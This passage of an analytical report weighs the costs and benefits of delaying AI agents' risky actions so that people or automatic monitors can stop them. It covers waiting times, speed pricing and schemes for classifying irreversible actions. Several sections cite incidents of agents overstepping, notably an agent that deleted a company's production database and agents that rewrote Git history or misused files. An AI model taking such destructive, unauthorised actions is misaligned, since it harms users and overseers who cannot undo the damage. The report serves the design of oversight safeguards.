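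OpenAI's own account of a later change is better evidence, although it gives no figures. Its *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened two of the thinking settings for GPT-5.2 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". In February it shortened the standard setting again after further tests. It had also shortened the extended setting by mistake, and restored it. OpenAI seems to have concluded that most people want a quicker answer by default, while some will choose to wait for a better one. It had earlier recommended a slower model, o3-pro, for difficult questions that were worth a wait of a few minutes.

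Withdrawing the router also removed a safeguard. According to The Decoder, the router had been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models better equipped to handle them. OpenAI justified the change by pointing out that the new fast model scored better on safety tests. A company can sometimes replace a slow safeguard by making the fast option safer, but this works less well for an enforced delay, because the wait itself provides the protection.

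### Waiting for a held action

The delay in Tan and colleagues' study resembled an enforced delay in that their server held back answers for a fixed time, but participants didn't know this, and many thought the AI was using the time to think. A person can cancel a held action only if the software tells them it is waiting. If a message says that a payment will go out in 30 seconds unless they stop it, they have no reason to think the agent is using the time to improve its work, so the small gain in perceived thoughtfulness will probably disappear.

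If an automatic monitor does the checking, a developer could let users believe the agent is still thinking. Tan and colleagues warn against this kind of pretence because it can lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. That would be particularly bad for a safeguard, since people overseeing AI already tend to trust it too much. Showing the monitor's real work, such as the checks it has completed, would be more honest. It might also make users value the service somewhat more, as Buell and Norton found, but nobody appears to have tested this with an action held for checking.

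The harm from waiting is more likely to carry over than the benefit. Adding 30 seconds to the median wait on compar:IA would bring it to 56 seconds, about the same as in the group that asked 0.9 points fewer follow-up questions. Adding 90 seconds would bring it to 116 seconds, close to the wait in the slowest group, which asked 3.6 points fewer. These comparisons are loose. Visitors could read the answers as they arrived, so an equally long wait with nothing to read might put off more people. But someone halfway through an important task has more reason to stay than a visitor trying out a free website.

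An agent can make a user wait many times in one task, while most of these studies examined one answer at a time. On compar:IA, slower answers later in a conversation were also followed by fewer further questions, although the congestion estimate was too imprecise to confirm that the delay was the cause. Delaying every action would make users wait repeatedly, which is a reason to delay only a few.

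Rare delays have their own drawback because people don't expect them. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which unusually slow responses reduced people's confidence once they were used to a certain speed. Someone who has watched fifty commands run within seconds may well mistake a 30-second hold for a crash. A short explanation could prevent this. In another study Tan and colleagues cite, a message such as "Analyzing your request..." made people trust a system more, whereas the loading icon that Maslych and colleagues tested didn't help. A notice that names the held action and counts down the time would be more informative than either.

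Users who still find the wait too long will look for a way around it. None of the experiments offered a way to switch the delay off, so they can't show how many people would use one. ChatGPT has an "Answer now" button that ends the model's thinking early, and the worst likely result of pressing it is a poorer answer. A similar button on a delayed action would save time when the user had already checked the action, but the delay wouldn't protect someone who pressed the button out of habit.

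## Waiting for agents that work for minutes or hours

People usually wait for a chatbot's answer, so a few extra seconds can matter, but they can do something else while an agent works. How much a delay in the agent's work matters therefore depends on how long it lasts, what they can do in the meantime, and when they need the result.

A user who watches the agent loses all the time they spend waiting. One who stays nearby for a minute or two, without knowing when the agent will finish, can get only a little done in that time. One who leaves a job to run for hours loses nothing from a delay unless the delay is longer than the slack, the time between when the job would have finished and when they need the result.

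### How long agents work at a stretch

Agents usually work only briefly before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

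A ten-minute delay is thirteen times as long as the median turn, but it would lengthen a 45-minute turn by less than a quarter.

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so these problems probably led users to interrupt only about one turn in a hundred.

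That is a poor measure of impatience. An agent that does more than the user wanted may have been working quickly, and a user who stops a crashed agent is right to do so. The figure also leaves out users who were annoyed but kept waiting. It does suggest that users act when an agent appears stuck, as one might during an unexplained delay.

More recent figures suggest that people are giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's data on Codex users. The share of individual users who submitted tasks that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. For tasks of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2%. These figures measure tasks by how long a person would need, and an agent may finish eight hours of human work far sooner. An automatic classifier estimated the task lengths, and OpenAI didn't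 report the classifier's accuracy.

OpenAI has more direct figures on running time. In an earlier post, Vaughan (2026) reports that a worker at the 99th percentile inside OpenAI ran agents for a total of 71 hours a day in June 2026, up 88% from early April. That is about three agents working around the clock. Nobody can watch that much work, so most of it must run unattended. Such heavy use is still unusual, since about 64% of individual Codex users didn't run more than one agent at a time.

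### Waits of a minute or two

The waits in between seem the most awkward. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call them agent micro-waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily, and asked them to describe their two or three most recent waits.

Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch its mistakes. This sometimes worked, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media. These distractions often lasted longer than they had intended. Pu and colleagues cite research in which people spent about 60% of their everyday waiting time on leisure, so some of this time may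 have served as rest, but the people they interviewed mostly didn't see it that way.

Part of the problem was that nobody could tell how long a wait would last. One participant said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researchers tried using a language model to predict the wait from the user's request and the first signs of progress. The predictions tended to be too long, and their accuracy depended heavily on the model and the platform, so the researchers abandoned the approach.

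The user might also have to return at any moment to answer the agent's question or restart a stalled run. Research on interruptions usually treats the time it takes to resume a task as the main drawback of leaving it. Pu and colleagues found that people who left an agent also had to keep checking on it, so they could never fully concentrate on their other task.

They then built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. It can read what the agent is doing but can't change it. Users can ask it questions or draft their next request there, and it lists choices the agent has made without instructions and ideas to explore. Sixteen people tried it, each completing one task of about 15 minutes with Sidecar and another without it. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools.

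Median waits were similar, at 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. Participants left the agent's tab during 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar, compared with 26 of 56 without it. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. With Sidecar, their median rating for how fragmented their attention felt fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, and their rating for progress during the wait rose from 2 to 5.

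The side chat also doubled the median rating for mental demand, from 2.5 to 5. Participants had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing, and found this hardest when suggestions concerned work several steps ahead or arrived in quick succession.

These results come from single sessions of about an hour, with tasks the researchers assigned. Five participants said that novelty affected how much they used Sidecar. The tab figures also miss some distractions, because a person could look at a phone while keeping the agent on screen.

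The result most relevant to safety is that six participants noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One said that such a warning could let a user stop a run early. This is some evidence that people can use a wait to check an agent's work if the software shows them what to check. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the study doesn't show how many problems participants missed. The agents were also building prototypes rather than doing anything dangerous.

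One advantage of an enforced delay over these waits is that its length is known in advance. A person who sees that an action will take effect in ten minutes can make coffee or answer an email. If they don't know when the wait will end, they are more likely to stay and watch.

But selective delays can begin at any point in a job, so the user still can't predict when the whole job will finish. If someone has to review each held action, every delay also interrupts them. Ten one-minute delays spread over an afternoon could therefore be more disruptive than a single ten-minute delay. A user who keeps getting interrupted may also switch the safeguard off.

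### What people pay for speed

The prices customers pay for faster answers are another clue to the cost of waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a model at more than one speed. The table gives their late-2026 prices per million tokens of input and output, from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's equivalent list.

| Model | Batch (input / output) | Standard (input / output) | Fast (input / output) |
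|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 |

Fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly as the standard service. With batch processing, the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, most results arrive within an hour, but a batch can take up to 24 hours, after which any unprocessed requests expire. OpenAI's batches can also take a day. OpenAI also sells flex processing at the same price as batch. Suenaga (2026), in *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing*, explains that flex answers arrive within the same request, but more slowly, and that the service is sometimes unavailable.

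Speed used to cost much more. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, it charged $30 and $150 for Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, pointed out that this was six times the normal price, apart from a half-price offer for the first ten days. By June, Anthropic charged only twice the standard price for fast mode on the newer Opus 4.8, although fast mode on older models still cost six times the standard price. OpenAI's terms improved too. It once charged Codex users double for 1.5 times the speed on GPT-5.4, and double the price now buys up to 2.5 times the speed.

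These prices give a rough value for time. In Zhu and colleagues' records of everyday coding, the average step took the model 11.5 seconds and cost about 11 cents at the standard price of recent Opus models. Fast mode would at best cut that time to 4.6 seconds. At double the price, the customer pays an extra 11 cents to save 6.9 seconds, or about $57 per hour saved. At six times the price, it would have been about $290 per hour. People who pay for fast mode on work like this presumably think their time, or their deadline, is worth at least what they pay.

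However, these prices also depend on what it costs providers to answer faster. Lechner explains in *The Economics of LLM Inference* that a chip can work on many requests at once, which makes each one cheaper but slower. To answer faster, the provider has to put fewer requests on each chip and charge more for each. Speeding up further can require special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times faster than standard.

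The price of faster service fell from six times the standard price to twice in four months. That fall is more likely to reflect cheaper supply, competition or a high introductory price than a large increase in users' patience, so the premium is not a good measure of impatience. The price lists also don't show how many customers choose each speed, so we can't use them to work out what time is worth to a typical user.

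The batch discount has similar problems. It partly pays customers for letting the provider choose when to do the work, and Anthropic warns that batches may slow down when demand is high. It is also a poor measure of how long customers will wait for agents. Because an agent works one step at a time, a 200-step task would take more than eight days if each request spent an hour in a batch. Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't offer the batch discount.

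OpenAI charges for predictability as well as speed. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises a more consistent pace during busy periods and sets speed targets, such as more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. People also told Pu and colleagues that they wanted to know how long a wait would last, but businesses may want predictable speeds for other reasons, such as promises to their own customers.

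### A ten-minute delay during live debugging

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long tasks that the agent does on its own. So an enforced delay would probably disrupt live debugging far more than long autonomous tasks.

Suppose an online shop's checkout has stopped working. An agent takes 45 seconds to write each fix, and a developer takes two minutes to test it. If the fifth fix works, the repair takes about 14 minutes. With a ten-minute delay on every attempt, it takes about 64 minutes, and the shop loses sales throughout. If the developer can test the fixes on a copy of the site, only the final change to the live site has to wait, and the repair takes about 24 minutes.

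At $57 an hour, each ten-minute delay would cost just under $10 of the developer's time, if they did nothing else while they waited. For a busy shop, the lost sales would probably matter much more. The delay also breaks up the developer's reasoning, because each result determines what they try next. If they switch to something unrelated while they wait, they can easily lose track of the problem.

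The developer is at least present and paying attention, so they can check the held action immediately. If they can release it after a one-minute check, they avoid most of the wait. But exempting debugging from delays altogether would be a mistake. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential problem, and a ten-minute delay would have been worthwhile for the chance to stop it.

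Debugging also makes up a shrinking share of agents' work. Its share fell by nearly half in Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, as people increasingly used the agent for whole jobs, such as deploying software, analysing data and writing documents. Not all debugging is urgent, and the total amount may still have grown because more people were using the tool.

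### The same delay in an overnight job

Suppose a developer starts a job at 7 p.m. that would finish at 1 a.m., and they will look at the result at 8 a.m. That leaves seven hours of slack, enough for 42 ten-minute delays in a row.

If the software delays 0.8% of the job's 200 tool calls by ten minutes each, it adds an average of 16 minutes, which the developer won't notice. If it delays 22% of them, the 44 delays add 7 hours and 20 minutes, and the job finishes 20 minutes late. Delaying every call would add more than 33 hours. A job with a whole night to spare can therefore absorb many unnecessary ten-minute delays, but not one on every action.

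Waiting need not cost much money either. Anthropic's hosted agent service charges 8 cents for each hour an agent is running, and doesn't charge while the agent waits for someone to confirm an action. The larger expense is reprocessing text that has dropped out of the cache, because the cheaper of Anthropic's two caches lasts only five minutes. At current Opus 5.5 prices, this adds about 60 cents per delay for the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data, or about $27 over 44 delays. A cache that lasts an hour would avoid most of this expense, but storing text in it costs more.

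An overnight delay doesn't give the developer a chance to review an action if they are asleep. If the agent decides at 11 p.m. to delete some old files, a ten-minute delay ends at 11:10 and the files are deleted before the developer sees the decision. An automatic monitor could still check the action during those ten minutes. The software could instead wake the developer, but someone who might get a call at any hour hasn't really left the agent to work unattended.

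Another option is to hold the action until morning. This does almost no harm if the action is the agent's last step, such as sending a finished report to a client. But if the agent needs the result at 11 p.m. to continue, the developer could lose most of the night's work. A fixed ten-minute delay suits neither case well. Without an automatic monitor, the length of an overnight delay has to depend on when someone will next be available to review the action.

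## Irreversible, costly and externally visible actions

To decide which actions to hold, a selective delay needs working definitions of "irreversible", "costly" and "externally visible".

An action is irreversible if those responsible for it can't restore the earlier state without unacceptable expense or effort. It is costly if a mistake could waste a lot of money or time, or destroy a lot of data, before anyone corrects it. It is externally visible if someone outside the user's workspace can see, receive or act on its effects.

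Emailing a patient's medical records to a stranger is irreversible, costly and externally visible, but these properties don't always occur together. Permanently deleting a scratch file that nobody needs is irreversible but trivial. Buying a $3,000 plane ticket is costly even if it's fully refundable. Correcting a typo on a public web page is externally visible but harmless. A rule that delays every action with at least one of these properties would waste time on the scratch file and the typo.

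Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who is trying to undo it. PocketOS couldn't restore its deleted database, but its provider Railway could.

An agent can break a rule by making a change, even if it can undo the change afterwards. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which tests agents in simulated business software, includes a task in which the agent must get approval from a Change Advisory Board before changing a record. An agent that skips this step can reset the field, but it still acted without authorisation. The paper calls this governance-irreversible, to distinguish it from deletions and outgoing messages that the tools themselves can't undo. The paper's list of tools labels the record-changing tool as reversible, so a system that delayed only tools labelled irreversible would let the unauthorised change through.

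### Restoration and compensation

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the responsible party must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A detailed log of changes can meet the first condition but does not help with the other two.

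Compensation makes up for an action without restoring the earlier state. The idea comes from 1980s database research on sagas, which are long transactions divided into steps, each with a matching step that offsets it if something later fails. In a typical case, a refund returns the buyer's money, but both companies' accounts still show the sale and the refund. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary apps through their screens, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. Before a user undoes a series of steps, the interface marks the effects that can't be compensated for, so that the user doesn't expect undo to cover everything.

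Compensation can be almost as good as restoration. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a database table and then deleted it. If the table used automatic numbering, the database kept an empty internal table that hadn't been there before, which hardly anyone would mind. A correction sent after a false accusation is also compensation, but it may repair very little.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose measuring this difference as residual loss, the loss that remains after every attempt to compensate, recover or revoke. A cancelled draft order leaves a much smaller loss than a completed order or a signed long-term contract. In the paper's simulation of agents that buy supplies, the company recovers an average of 75% of a mistaken purchase, so a $10,000 order loses $2,500 on average. The software cautiously counts the loss as $5,200, which only one in twenty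 such purchases would exceed. These recovery rates are assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that leaked data and damaged reputations are hard to express in money.

The simulation also shows that actions can be costly together even when none is costly alone. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the unrecoverable losses averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. A delay triggered only by the size of each order would also fail to account for the combined risk.

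### Classes and scores

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
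| R2: compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing will recall it or make up for it | Publishing confidential information | Never act without permission |

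The most serious effect of an action determines its class, and an action that the software doesn't recognise goes into R4. The details of a call can lower the class, so a preview of a file edit ranks below the edit. A company can also lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. Nothing can lower the class of a disclosure, because people still know what they have read after a backup is restored.

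These policies rely on approval prompts, but a selective delay could use the same classes, for example by holding every action rated R2 or higher. It would still need a separate measure of cost, because permanently deleting the worthless scratch file is rated R4, higher than the refundable $3,000 ticket at R2.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible to study how easily an agent can adapt when its user changes their mind partway through a task. It uses "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, so this class matches R0. The term normally also covers actions that have no further effect when repeated, such as deleting a file. The reversible and compensable classes correspond roughly to R1 and R2. The paper has no separate class for actions that are hard to recover from, and treats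 an action as irreversible if compensation would be prohibitively expensive.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Either can be right, depending on the email, because a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked salary list. The software has to decide whether to delay an email before anyone knows which kind of mistake the agent has made, so the stricter classification is safer unless the software can judge the content.

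Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person records how its effects can be undone and assigns a weight, *w*, for confidence in that record. The score of one step then depends on the kind of undo:

- exact inverse: *w*
- inverse that works only under some condition: *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0
- compensation: *w* × (1 − loss)
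- irreversible use of something, or an effect on the outside world: 0

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and in the main tests the software refused any call that scored below 0.80. At full confidence, a booking with a cancellation loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 and would be allowed, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7 and would be refused. The score can therefore separate a small cancellation fee from a large one, which the R2 class alone can't do.

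However, the losses are a person's estimates, and scoring a sequence by its weakest step ignores how losses accumulate. A hundred bookings that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together, even though the fees add up. A high score also doesn't mean that the user wanted the action. In simulated customer service, refusing low-scoring calls had mixed effects on usefulness, raising the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work.

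### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose an agent publishes a post and deletes it an hour later, after people have read it. The deletion restores the web page, but publishing the post still fails the condition that no outsider has seen the change. Publishing it is R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme and scores zero in POLAR.

How much harm remains depends on what the post contained. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can unread a leaked credential. If nobody has used a leaked password yet, its owner can still replace it so that it no longer works, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

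A refundable purchase is costly and visible to the seller, but a refund can compensate for it. If a $1,000 booking has a $50 cancellation fee, cancelling it leaves a loss of $50 plus the time someone spends on the cancellation. The buyer can't undo the purchase alone, because the seller has to return the money. A right to a refund limits the loss only if someone notices the mistake and claims the refund in time.

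In Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code, a force-push by an agent overwrites the team's shared history with the agent's version. This can remove changes that colleagues have added since the agent last checked. Those changes often survive on a colleague's computer, so the team can usually recover them, though it may need that colleague's help. Anyone who has started work from the new history will also have to reconcile two versions. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, the force-push would be R3, or R4 if no copy of the lost work remains.

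Even ordinary undo commands can remove the wrong change from shared code. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool record a change in Git, and then a colleague recorded another. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

Restoring a file can cause a similar loss. In another of their tests, the software saved a file, the agent edited it, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test file, putting the saved copy back restored the original text exactly but erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

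An undo can therefore restore the original state and still do harm. The condition that nobody has acted on the change rules out this case if a colleague counts as an outsider, but readers could easily take it to cover only people outside the company. It would be clearer to add that an undo must preserve any legitimate work done since the change.

Some changes are private except for a notification they trigger. Suppose an agent moves a task's due date in a company's project tracker, and the tracker automatically emails everyone who follows the task. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by how easily the agent can restore the date, and disregard the emails because they are incidental. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, since a reviewer who counts the emails would choose a higher class.

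When deciding whether to delay an action, it makes more sense to ask what the recipients might do. If an email gives the wrong due date, a second email can correct it with little harm. An automatic notice that an order has been cancelled may lead a customer to buy elsewhere, and the agent can't reverse that by reopening the order. The software should treat a change as externally visible if it triggers a notification that could prompt an outsider to act.

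### How the chance to undo runs out

An action that someone can undo now may be irreversible next week. Railway's customers have 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume. Sellers set deadlines for refunds, and companies eventually overwrite old backups. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi's records can include an undo window, and a company that saves an earlier state must say how long it will keep that state.

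Other people can also make an action impossible to undo, and this can happen at any time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, the tool had already made an update permanent by the time it returned a result, so the database's command for cancelling a transaction had nothing to cancel. A saved copy of the old value still made an undo possible, even after someone had changed a different row. Once someone had changed the same row, the undo did not restore the old value, because that would have overwritten the newer one. This could happen within seconds in a busy shared database, but might never happen in a private one.

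POLAR checks some of these conditions before the agent acts, but they may no longer hold when someone discovers a mistake. People therefore need to notice the mistake before the undo window closes. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that made clear when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% found out later, and 8% were still unaware when someone else, typically a security researcher, reported the problem. These proportions probably overstate how quickly people notice, because harm that nobody has noticed rarely gets into a public report.

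A tool whose actions can be undone for ten minutes shouldn't get the same label as one whose actions can be undone for a month. If the user is asleep, an action with a ten-minute undo window is effectively irreversible.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available estimate is that 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic got this figure by having Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, but some of those emails would be compensable rather than irreversible under Zhai and colleagues' definition.

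The sample covers only one provider's models, between late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Each call counts equally, so an agent that edits a file a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as one that makes a single payment. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so the large share of coding calls probably lowers the figure for irreversible actions. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions far more often.

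Claude also judged each call separately. Deleting one of two backups is recoverable while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both in turn has destroyed the data. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and thought many of the riskiest actions were tests.

Even if the 0.8% figure is exact, it covers only irreversible actions. A selective delay would also apply to reversible actions that are costly or externally visible, so it would hold more than 0.8% of calls.

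Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo, in which agents do simulated customer service and office work. They found a much higher figure for a broader category: about 22% of tool calls had external effects, which they identified from words such as "pay", "delete", "update" and "send". In a replay of harmless runs from AgentDojo and a successor to τ-bench, Waghmare and Sufi's classes would have held almost the same share of calls, but this is weak confirmation because the benchmarks overlap. Many of these actions are easy to undo, and the tasks revolve around changing orders and bookings, so 22% is probably too high for everyday coding.

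Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also found that an agent's external effects tended to come near the end of a run, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that coding agents inspect things before they change them.

The coding tool Cursor uses a small model, called a classifier, to check some actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that, in real use, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Most actions never reach it because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox. It blocks actions that look risky in light of the user's request, so it could allow a permanent deletion that the user clearly asked for and block a reversible change that the user didn't request.

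### Counting tools instead of actions

Some research counts the tools available to agents, which is easier than observing what agents do. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 62.1% in R0 (tools that can't change anything), 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that could change something were in R4.

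The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may differ from a fifth, because agents use some tools more than others. If an agent has four tools for reading and one for deleting, 20% of its tools are irreversible. But if it reads 99 times for each deletion, only 1% of its actions are. Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference when they use the share of tools that aren't fully reversible to estimate how many costly actions a task will contain. Their calculation works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often.

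*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) shows that the difference can also go in the opposite direction. Tools that act on the outside world, for example by editing files or sending emails, made up 36% of 177,436 public MCP tools but 65% of downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, and an agent may never call some of those tools.

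Stein didn't measure reversibility, and many of the acting tools only edit files. But the range of possible actions is growing quickly. Acting tools accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. If agents use these servers widely, Anthropic's 0.8% figure may already be out of date.

The classes in the registry are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, chosen to include plenty from every class. He left two undecided. Of his other 148 ratings, only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

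The registry and the review mostly agreed about which tools change nothing (R0) and which do something irreversible (R4), but not about how recoverable the effects of the other tools are. For tools that the registry placed in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 for R1, R2 and R3 together. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class.

Many of these differences would change which tools a selective delay holds. If the software held every tool rated R2 or higher, using the review's ratings instead of the registry's would add 36 of the 148 tools to those held and remove two. Applying the review's ratings to the whole registry in proportion would raise the share in R4 from 21.5% to about 31%, though this projection is rough because it treats the 34 reviewed R0 tools as typical of all 333.

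Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because a tool's effects depend on where the agent uses it. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tabs and tried to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. A "close tab" tool could therefore belong in different classes depending on the browser and the website.

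### How often mistakes are hard to undo

Most agent actions are not mistakes, so a company also needs to know how often agents cause damage that people can't easily repair. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build.

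Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. In one case, the agent rewrote Git history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases. This gives some support for treating external effects as a warning sign.

The exact number is doubtful. A language model assigned the severity labels, and it agreed with human experts on only 64 of 100 test cases. If 1% of the 1,361 episodes labelled easy to reverse were hard to reverse, the total would more than double. The study also leaves out damage that the developer repaired without comment or never noticed.

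Damage was hard to reverse far more often in Zhong and colleagues' public reports than in Tang and colleagues' sessions. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss, 29% a recovery that took substantial effort and 31% an easy one. In the sessions, less than 1% of the damage was hard to reverse. Much of the gap probably comes from what people choose to report, since someone who loses a home directory is likelier to write about it in public than someone who gets a file back in ten seconds.

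## The argument for delaying only risky actions

Most of what agents do causes no lasting damage, so delaying every action wastes a lot of time. To decide whether a particular action is worth delaying, a company can compare what the delay is likely to save with what it costs. The delay is worthwhile only if:

chance the action is harmful × chance the delay lets someone stop it × loss left after the best available undo > cost of waiting

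The left side is the average loss that the delay prevents. Suppose a payment has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reviewer would stop half of the wrong ones, and a wrong payment loses $500 after any refund. The delay then saves $5 per payment on average, so it is worthwhile if waiting costs less than $5.

The chance of harm depends on the agent as well as the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that agents are more likely to fail in subtle or cascading ways if they choose and combine their own tools or remember things between sessions. The same deletion may therefore be worth delaying for one agent but not for another.

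To stop a harmful action, a person or monitor has to look at it during the delay, recognise the problem and cancel in time. The chances of these three steps multiply, so if a person looks at 60% of held actions, recognises half of the errors among them and cancels those in time, the delay stops 30% of errors.

The loss left after an undo includes any harm done before the undo takes effect. PocketOS got its database back, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the outage effectively halted business for some of the company's clients. This loss can also be hard to estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the cloud provider's first replies suggested that it couldn't recover the database or any backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had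 made the backups look unavailable to the customer. If the people involved couldn't tell how bad the loss was after the deletion, it would have been hard for software to predict beforehand.

Better tools can reduce the loss. Zhai and colleagues suggest making actions reversible by default, adding ways to compensate for them, and moving irreversible steps to later in a task. If a provider keeps deleted files for 48 hours, for example, delaying the deletion prevents much less harm.

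The losses from waiting include the user's time, reduced output and work that arrives too late. An estimate should also include the cost of checking, since Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. *When Should Users Check?* uses a narrower formal model, which schedules confirmations to minimise the expected total time and so doesn't separately account for losses that more time can't repair.

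### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes 200 actions, two of which are risky. Each action has a 1% chance of being wrong. A wrong action loses $1,000 if it is risky and $5 if it isn't. A 30-second delay catches half of the wrong actions. Waiting costs $1 a minute, which is close to the $57 an hour that users of Anthropic's fast mode pay to save time, so each delay costs 50 cents.

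Each delay costs 50 cents. Delaying a risky action saves $5 (1% × 50% × $1,000), ten times that cost, while delaying an ordinary action saves 2.5 cents, a twentieth of it.

| | No delay | Blanket delay | Selective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions held | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Average loss from errors | $29.90 | $14.95 | $19.90 |
| Cost of waiting | $0 | $100.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $29.90 | $114.95 | $20.90 |

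The blanket delay prevents $14.95 of losses and costs $100, so the company would do better with no delay. The selective delay costs $1 and prevents $10 of losses, which is 67% of what the blanket delay prevents.

The next table shows how far each assumption can change, with the others held fixed, before delaying even the risky actions costs more than it saves.

| Assumption | Value in the example | The selective delay stops paying if it is |
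|---|---|---|
| Chance that a risky action is wrong | 1% | below 0.1% |
| Share of errors the delay catches | 50% | below 5% |
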